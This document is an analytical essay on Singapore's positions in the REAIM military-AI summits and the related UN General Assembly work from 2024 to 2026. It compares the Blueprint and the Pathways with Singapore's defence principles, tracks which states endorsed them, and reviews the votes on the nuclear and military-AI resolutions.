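Ng's argument that competition between states makes a global consensus necessary holds for only some rules. A state benefits from testing its weapons so that they do not fail, whatever its neighbours do, and Singapore adopted its own principles in 2021 without waiting for other states. A global consensus on such rules is useful but hardly necessary. Other rules, such as requiring a person to approve each strike, can put a state at a disadvantage when an enemy's system fires in milliseconds. Restraint by one state may then only weaken it, so Ng was right that others have to join.

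But the rivalry that makes a common rule necessary also gives each state a reason not to join, or to endorse the rule and quietly ignore it. Wide endorsement does not solve this unless states can check each other's compliance, and the Blueprint provides no way to do so. Brekelmans, blunter than Ng about this, told Reuters that "we will never have the whole world on board" and called what to do about countries that don't comply a complicated dilemma.

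The day after the summit, Singapore's other speaker in Seoul that week made a more modest case at a separate defence conference. In *Speech by Senior Minister of State for Defence Mr Heng Chee How*, Heng (2024) said that states should "pre-empt fault lines" in AI, cyber and space. He valued REAIM as a place to develop understanding and shape norms, and did not mention regulation. His account better describes what the summit could deliver.

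### Does the Blueprint match Singapore's principles?

Ng told the roundtable that Singapore endorsed the Blueprint because "it is aligned to our national and defence sector blueprint". The table compares Singapore's four principles with the most similar paragraphs of the Blueprint. It uses the fuller wording of the principles that the Government of Singapore sent to the UN in 2025.

| Singapore's principle | Nearest Blueprint paragraphs | How well they match |
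|---|---|---|
| Responsible | 9(c) | Well on accountability. Singapore also specifies developers and users, and wants well-defined intended uses, which the Blueprint omits |
| Reliable | 9(d), 10 | Closely. Both cover testing and unintended bias |
| Robust | 9(f), 10 | Well on explainability and cyber security. Only Singapore mentions attacks designed to fool an AI |
| Safe | 9(d) | Loosely. The Blueprint covers malfunctions in general, Singapore also the people and equipment nearby |

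Each of Singapore's four principles has a counterpart in the Blueprint, and in places Singapore's wording is more exact. In this sense Ng's claim holds. But much of the Blueprint has no equivalent in the principles, which contain nothing about international law, human judgement over the use of force, control of nuclear decisions, legal reviews of weapons, data governance, or keeping military AI away from irresponsible actors. The nuclear clause places no constraint on Singapore, which has no nuclear weapons, but the clause on the use of force applies to its armed forces.

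Ng was aware of this element, since he praised the Blueprint at the luncheon for "ensuring appropriate human decision making at crisis points". He may also have been referring to more than the four principles, because he mentioned the national AI strategy too. But "aligned" suggests that Singapore had nothing left to do, and Singapore had published nothing to show that this was true of human control.

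The 2025 submission suggests that Singapore adopted the summit's language on law in its diplomacy but left its published defence principles unchanged. Its sentence on complying with international humanitarian law follows the Blueprint's preamble almost word for word. Singapore listed the same four principles as before and did not add a fifth on human control.

### "The jury is still out"

On 14 February 2025, Ng spoke at a roundtable on allied AI run by the Aspen Strategy Group, an American policy forum, and Amazon Web Services. He listed the initiatives that Singapore supported, including REAIM, and said that "the jury is still out" on whether states could reach a global consensus on civilian AI, let alone military AI.

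This is consistent with what he said in Seoul, where he had called consensus necessary but said there were many obstacles to it. If well-meaning countries need a consensus to reach their goals and may never get one, they also need a fallback, and most of the February speech was about that. Singapore had assumed that AI would enter military operations and had asked only "how quickly, and how large a role". In 2022 it created a fourth armed service, the Digital and Intelligence Service, with AI among its main priorities. It opened a joint research laboratory with France in 2023 and signed agreements on defence innovation and AI with the United States in 2024.

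The audience matters here, since speakers tend to discuss capability at a meeting about strengthening allies' "technological edge" and rules at a summit on responsible AI. But Singapore was evidently pursuing both, and was one of the countries Ng described as wanting an advantage.

### Harjani's objection

The Blueprint gives little detail on risk assessments, although Ng described it as "practical guidelines" and Brekelmans told Reuters that it laid out what kind of risk assessments states should make. The preamble mentions the need to identify, assess and address risks, and paragraph 10 names types of test without specifying who should run them or what counts as a pass. Even South Korea's foreign minister called the document a foundation and said that the work ahead was to turn principles into concrete actions (Cho, 2024, *Closing Remarks by H.E. Cho Tae-yul*).

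Harjani's main criticism was that the Blueprint would not advance governance unless countries committed resources to it, though he thought it was a real step forward on nuclear weapons, legal reviews and data. For example, the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions already obliges its parties to review whether a new weapon would break international law, yet few countries have the capacity to do this. AI makes these reviews harder because it is a general-purpose technology, not a countable object like a missile. Paragraph 11 of the Blueprint encourages legal reviews, but this does little to help defence ministries that have no staff to carry them out.

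His remedy was working groups on specific issues, each led by one of the five co-hosts, so that they would share the burden. The Global Commission on REAIM, an expert body that the Netherlands set up after the first summit, could support the groups with money from the endorsing states. This would have made co-hosting a continuing job for Singapore, perhaps leading the group on testing, where its own principles are most developed. The plan's weakness was that it treated the co-hosts as a standing group, when they had taken on the role for one summit. When REAIM held its Asia-Pacific consultation in May 2025, the co-hosts were South Korea, Spain and the Netherlands.

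Nothing seems to have come of the proposal. In July 2026 Harjani was still recommending working groups in RSIS's *Framing Expectations for the Fourth REAIM Summit*. He traced the idea to the American-led Political Declaration, whose endorsers had formed groups on assurance, accountability and oversight before the change of administration in Washington paused the work in early 2025. In RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), Harjani and Mei Ching Liu observed that states are wary of new multilateral bodies because of the resources needed to sustain them, which is probably part of the reason REAIM has no working groups.

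Kenya will host the fourth summit in Nairobi on 14 and 15 April 2027, according to the Kenyan Ministry of Defence's *Kenya Champions Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) to Shape Global Security*. Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, has promised a focus on "practical implementation" through training, stronger institutions and international cooperation (Etyang, 2026, *Kenya to host global military AI summit in 2027*). Neither announcement mentions working groups or funding.

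## A Coruña and the United Nations, 2025 to 2026

By the time the third REAIM summit met, governments had a second forum for discussing military AI as a whole, the UN General Assembly. The Netherlands and South Korea had taken the subject there, and the Assembly passed their first resolution on it, 79/239, in 2024. The secretary-general then collected member states' views for a report, and Singapore sent a three-page submission in 2025.

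### Singapore's case for a UN working group

The Government of Singapore began by writing that multilateral institutions and laws are critical for the survival of all states, and small states in particular. It did not explain how this relates to AI, but the connection is easy to infer. A city-state cannot match a major power's spending on military AI, so it gains from any rule that restrains larger armed forces along with its own.

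The second paragraph closely follows the preamble of the Blueprint, which Singapore had endorsed in Seoul. It calls on armed forces to use AI responsibly throughout a system's life and to obey international law, especially humanitarian law.

The government then named greater precision and better situational awareness as benefits, because both could reduce harm to civilians. It named escalation and miscalculation as risks "in the absence of appropriate governance frameworks". That qualification is rather optimistic, because a well-tested system can still misread a radar track, and two countries with excellent national frameworks can still escalate against each other.

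Singapore ended with its most specific proposal, saying it would be "favourably disposed" to an open-ended working group on military AI, a UN body that every member state may join. It wanted technologists, military planners, international lawyers and policy professionals to take part, "amongst others". The government had consulted the same four professions on its own defence principles. The list does not name campaign groups, which have pressed hardest for limits on autonomous weapons, so they could take part only as "others".

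Singapore knew this kind of body well. Zaqy Mohamad (2025) told the Seoul Defense Dialogue on 9 September, in *Speech by Senior Minister of State for Defence Zaqy Mohamad*, that Singapore had chaired the UN's open-ended working group on the security of information and communication technologies from 2021 to 2025. In July 2025 the group adopted its final report by consensus and agreed on a permanent successor. This was a diplomatic success, but it also showed the limits of the format. According to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic transcript, Iran's delegate complained in November 2025 that states still differed significantly over how international law applies to cyberspace after some 25 years of UN talks. Iran was arguing against a resolution on military AI, so it had an interest in emphasising the lack of progress.

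Zaqy described REAIM as the first global platform on military AI and placed it alongside the UN and ASEAN, without ranking them. He argued that innovation had outpaced governance, citing the war in Ukraine, where Russia had gone from one major strike a month in 2022 to one every eight days with cheap drones. He called for "rules of the road" but did not propose any. He was firmer on responsibility, saying, "Autonomous does not mean unaccountable." Like the Call to Action, his statement settles who is accountable for an attack but leaves open whether a person has to approve it.

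### Forty-five endorsements

The summit took place in A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026, some months later than planned. Of the 85 states present, 35 endorsed the Pathways to Action, compared with 61 of 96 that had endorsed the Blueprint in Seoul. By late February, when Manoj Harjani and Mei Ching Liu assessed the summit for RSIS, 40 states had endorsed the Pathways, and REAIM's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) listed 45 by July. Neither the United States nor China was among them, which made the Pathways the first REAIM document that neither had endorsed.

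Harjani and Liu blamed the delay for some lost momentum. They also blamed worsening relations between the United States and both China and Europe, where the possible annexation of Greenland had caused alarm. The American absence fits a wider policy change, since the United States also voted against the next UN resolution on military AI. But it accounts for only one missing name, and the list was still sixteen names shorter than the Blueprint's.

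Singapore is on the July list, as are the other four co-hosts of the Seoul summit. The list has no dates, so Singapore may have endorsed in A Coruña or in the following months. It is also unclear who represented Singapore at the summit. *Speech by Senior Minister of State for Defence, Mr Zaqy Mohamad* (Zaqy Mohamad, 2026) shows that Zaqy was giving a keynote address at an aerospace conference in Singapore on the morning of the summit's first day. He could have reached Spain for the second day, but it would have taken some effort.

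The table follows the fifteen governments that took part in the 2024 consultation in Singapore through all three documents.

| Government | Call to Action (2023) | Blueprint (2024) | Pathways (by July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Netherlands | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| South Korea | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Australia | Yes | Not confirmed | Yes |
| Japan | Yes | Not confirmed | Yes |
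| Pakistan | No | Yes | Yes |
| Philippines | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mongolia | Yes | Not confirmed | No |
| New Zealand | Yes | Not confirmed | No |
| China | Yes | No | No |
| Malaysia | Yes | No | No |
| India | No | No | No |
| Indonesia | No | No | No |
| Thailand | No | No | No |
| Vietnam | No | No | No |

Nine of the fifteen had endorsed the Call to Action before the consultation, and seven have endorsed the Pathways. Pakistan and the Philippines joined after 2023, while China, Malaysia, Mongolia and New Zealand are missing from the Pathways list. This is a poor result for meetings intended to widen support, although governments may have benefited from the discussion in ways that endorsements do not measure. Singapore and the Philippines are the only ASEAN members on the Pathways list. Brunei endorsed the Blueprint but is not on it.

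### What the Pathways add

The text, published by REAIM, has 28 paragraphs, and its drafters announced that "the time has come" to put the principles of the first two documents into operation. Many of the recommendations are things that a defence ministry could actually check off:

- name a national focal point, such as a "Chief Responsible AI Officer", to coordinate the work across government (paragraph 21);
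- keep audit trails and documentation over a system's whole life, with a way to report incidents (paragraph 18);
- assess legal, humanitarian and operational risks before deployment, and update the assessment as conditions change (paragraph 14);
- test each system for defined use cases and write the testing requirements into doctrine and procurement (paragraph 15).

If an AI-assisted strike kills civilians, an investigator needs an audit trail showing which version of the software was running, what data it had, what it recommended and what the operator did next. Without those records, it is hard to apply the principle that "humans remain responsible" to any particular person. Paragraph 20 connects these records to responsibility by suggesting digital forensics and clear procedures for reviews after an action.

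Paragraph 23 covers voluntary confidence-building measures between states. Governments could exchange their national policies and their methods for legal reviews, hold joint exercises, visit one another's facilities and consider arrangements for communicating in a crisis. These measures make an accident less likely to look like an attack, so rivals can use them without trusting each other much. The information exchanges and the visits apply only where "consistent with national security".

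Paragraph 11 covers assurance, the methods for showing that a system is reliable and secure. It warns that capabilities may advance faster than these methods, "including Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) or even Artificial Superintelligence (ASI)". AGI usually means AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks, and superintelligence means AI that far exceeds them. The paragraph calls for anticipating such advances but does not indicate what an armed force should do if it could no longer test its AI systems.

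The listed steps are invitations, although verbs such as "conduct", "maintain" and "ensure" make them read like orders. In paragraph 7, the endorsers "invite all stakeholders, as applicable" to take these steps, which includes companies, universities and civil society as well as states. The wording on the focal point is weaker still, because in paragraph 21 the endorsers invite states only to "encourage" the designation of one. No endorser has to report on what it has done, which was Teeratanabodee's complaint about the Call to Action three years earlier.

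The Pathways match Singapore's defence principles more closely than the Blueprint did. They cover well-defined uses and inputs made to fool an AI, two of Singapore's points that the Blueprint left out. Paragraph 14 adds emergent behaviour, the risk that Singapore's principle of responsibility is meant to address. Singapore may have argued for these points, but they are also common ideas in software engineering, and the American declaration of 2023 had already included "well-defined uses".

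### The missing nuclear clause

In Seoul, the endorsers had called human control "especially crucial" for actions that inform and execute nuclear decisions. The Pathways do not mention nuclear weapons, and they omit the Blueprint's phrase about human judgement and control over the use of force. The only remaining provision on human judgement is paragraph 12, under which decision-support systems should "support, not replace" human judgement, with a degree of human involvement that depends on the context, the function, the operator's fatigue and several other factors.

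The omission looks deliberate. The Pathways build on the earlier documents and arguably had no need to repeat them, but they do repeat other principles, including legal compliance and human accountability.

Harjani and Liu found the lack of a nuclear clause in the Pathways unsurprising because nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on how they deploy their arsenals. They pointed to General Assembly resolution 80/23 of December 2025, in which the Assembly demanded that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command and communications systems, including those that use AI. All nine nuclear-armed states opposed it or abstained, as RSIS (2026) also noted. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan had all accepted the Blueprint's nuclear clause only two years before the Pathways. They may have found it easier to call something "crucial"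 in a political text than to let the Assembly "demand" it. In that case, a clause like the one from Seoul might still have been possible in A Coruña, and somebody chose not to press for it.

The Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, votes on draft resolutions before the full Assembly does. On 31 October 2025 Singapore voted there for the nuclear draft and for the two paragraphs that the committee voted on separately, according to the UN General Assembly's *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025). Mexico had introduced the draft, and Singapore did not co-sponsor it.

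The vote put Singapore at odds with the governments that run REAIM. The Netherlands, South Korea and Spain all abstained, and South Korea voted against one paragraph that was put to a separate vote. Britain opposed the draft and Kenya supported it, so the five co-hosts of the Seoul summit split three ways. An obvious reason is that the Netherlands, Spain and South Korea, unlike Singapore, are American allies that rely on nuclear deterrence. Every other member of ASEAN also voted in favour, and most of them have not endorsed REAIM's documents. The full Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions.

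### Did the UN displace REAIM?

Some observers attributed the thin support in A Coruña to the UN's growing role, an explanation Harjani and Liu called misleading. They replied that the Netherlands and South Korea had sponsored both General Assembly resolutions on military AI, one in 2024 and its successor, 80/58, in 2025. In their view, the two governments were trying to bring ideas from the summits to more states, and the UN work complemented REAIM.

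This answer explains the sponsors' intentions well, but it is weaker for other governments, which can use the UN as a substitute whatever the sponsors intended. The voting suggests that many do. The Assembly adopted resolution 80/58 by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, as reported in the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. None of the fifteen governments from the Singapore consultation opposed it or abstained, though only seven have endorsed the Pathways. China, which had refused the Blueprint, voted for the resolution in committee, and so did India. Voting for the resolution was easy, however, because its main new element was three days of informal talks in Geneva, whereas the Pathways contain a long list of things for governments to do at home.

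Afina reports that many states at the five regional consultations of 2025 preferred UN processes for deliberations between governments. The finding is fairly credible because South Korea and Spain, which paid for the study, do not gain from hearing that states would rather meet elsewhere. Participants still saw a role for REAIM in problems of implementation that involve companies as well as governments, provided it did not duplicate or compete with the UN. The Pathways similarly describe REAIM as a place to "incubate and nurture ideas" that reinforce parallel initiatives.

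The disputes that trouble REAIM also arise at the UN. In the First Committee, the Dutch delegate promised a "gradual step by step approach" with no fixed endpoint, and said that 63 states had co-sponsored the draft. Russia objected that the text promoted an exclusively Western approach based on "so called" responsible use, and that humanitarian law contains no criteria for such use. It cited the REAIM summits as the main example of the non-inclusive formats the sponsors were promoting. The United States, which had supported the 2024 resolution, now warned of an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Washington had turned away from both REAIM and the UN's work on the issue, so the UN was not an alternative for it.

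Singapore was not among the ten states that opposed or abstained on resolution 80/58. In committee it had voted for the paragraph that set up the Geneva talks, and for another on the participation of companies, researchers and civil society, which Russia and the United States opposed. Both votes match its submission, in which it also wrote of building on support for the 2024 resolution. Its backing for the UN track has therefore been steady.

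Harjani and Liu had wider doubts about REAIM. The Global Commission on REAIM made five core recommendations in September 2025, and they found only two in the Pathways, on anchoring military AI in law and ethics and on national policies that guarantee human responsibility. The other three were a binding agreement on human control of nuclear weapons, a permanent mechanism for dialogue and a central network of experts. They were a little harsh about the network, since paragraph 24 of the Pathways suggests regional centres of excellence, knowledge-sharing hubs and directories of contacts. They also thought that after three outcome documents a fourth summit should focus on practical guardrails, but in February 2026 they could not tell whether there would be one.

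### Three days in Geneva

The talks took place from 15 to 17 June 2026. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, reported for the Arms Control Association that they were the first UN gathering on military AI and international security open to all member states and to non-governmental organisations, and that the United States did not attend. Participants discussed systems already in use, including the Maven Smart System, which had helped American forces identify targets in Iran earlier that year. Many worried that faster decisions leave less time for informed judgement and so raise the risk of escalation and civilian deaths.

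Participants did not agree on a response. Proposals ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Russia rejected binding measures of any kind. Most participants thought further consultations would be useful, and the South Korean ambassador, Song Si-Jin, asked states to prepare options for the General Assembly's autumn session.

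India's ambassador, Charanjeet Singh, told the meeting that accountability for the use of force "cannot be transferred to machines", according to NDTV. The Blueprint, which India had declined to endorse, uses nearly the same wording. The principle seems to have spread beyond the states that endorsed the Blueprint, although India may have taken it from other UN discussions.

Klare does not mention Singapore, and it is unclear whether its delegation spoke, but the outcome was close to what Singapore had hoped for in 2025. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy suggested in *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) that the exchange could lead to a single, more permanent forum for military AI and related issues. It expected this to be difficult because many initiatives already existed and the major powers were reluctant to make norms together. An open-ended working group could be such a forum. If it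 decided by consensus, as Singapore's cyber group had, Russia alone could block any binding result.

### From tool to actor

A month after Geneva, Singapore's defence ministry gave its most searching account so far of how AI affects responsibility. Joseph Leong, the ministry's permanent secretary and senior civil servant, spoke on 20 July at the dinner of a cyber security symposium in Singapore. He said that technology, which Zaqy had called "a tool" in Seoul ten months earlier, was moving "from just a tool, to an actor in its own right" (Leong, 2026, *Opening Remarks by Permanent Secretary (Defence), Mr Joseph Leong*). He was referring to AI agents, systems that "evaluate, decide and execute at machine speed and scale", and noted that they already hunt for malicious software without supervision.

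"Machines cannot carry responsibility — people and institutions must," Leong said. But he thought greater autonomy raised new questions about what human accountability means, especially where agents can carry out "lethal tasks". Singapore's published principles hold developers and users responsible for outcomes. If an agent chooses and acts within milliseconds, its user may have done nothing but switch it on, and the principles do not specify what that user should have checked beforehand or been able to stop. Leong asked how to "design for accountability" and insisted that commanders and senior officials could not leave the answer to IT teams, but he did not offer one himself.

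He cited the Global Commission on REAIM as the kind of platform such questions require, with its former chairman, Yun Byung-se, in the audience. He did not mention the summits or the Pathways. Singapore will chair the ASEAN defence ministers' meeting in 2027, and for that year he announced plans for guidelines on carrying out eleven UN norms on state behaviour in cyberspace and for a first regional cyber exercise. There may also be plans for military AI, which would not necessarily come up at a cyber event. The symposium had one advantage over A Coruña as a meeting place. MINDEF's *Defence Officials and Experts Discuss Building Digital and Information Resilience* (2026) lists both China and the United States among the partners the symposium brings together.

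Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, came closer to naming limits in September. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) reported that he told the General Assembly that states should explore a UN framework convention on AI safeguards. The proposal covered AI in general, but parts of it bear on armed forces. Balakrishnan asked whether people wanted "the nuclear button" in the hands of a human being or an AI, which fits Singapore's vote on resolution 80/23. He warned that rogue actors could use AI to make biological and other weapons of mass destruction. He also called for clear limits on what autonomous systems may do, and for ways to intervene when they misbehave. Applying this to its own armed forces would require Singapore to adopt a rule on human supervision, which its defence principles still lack.
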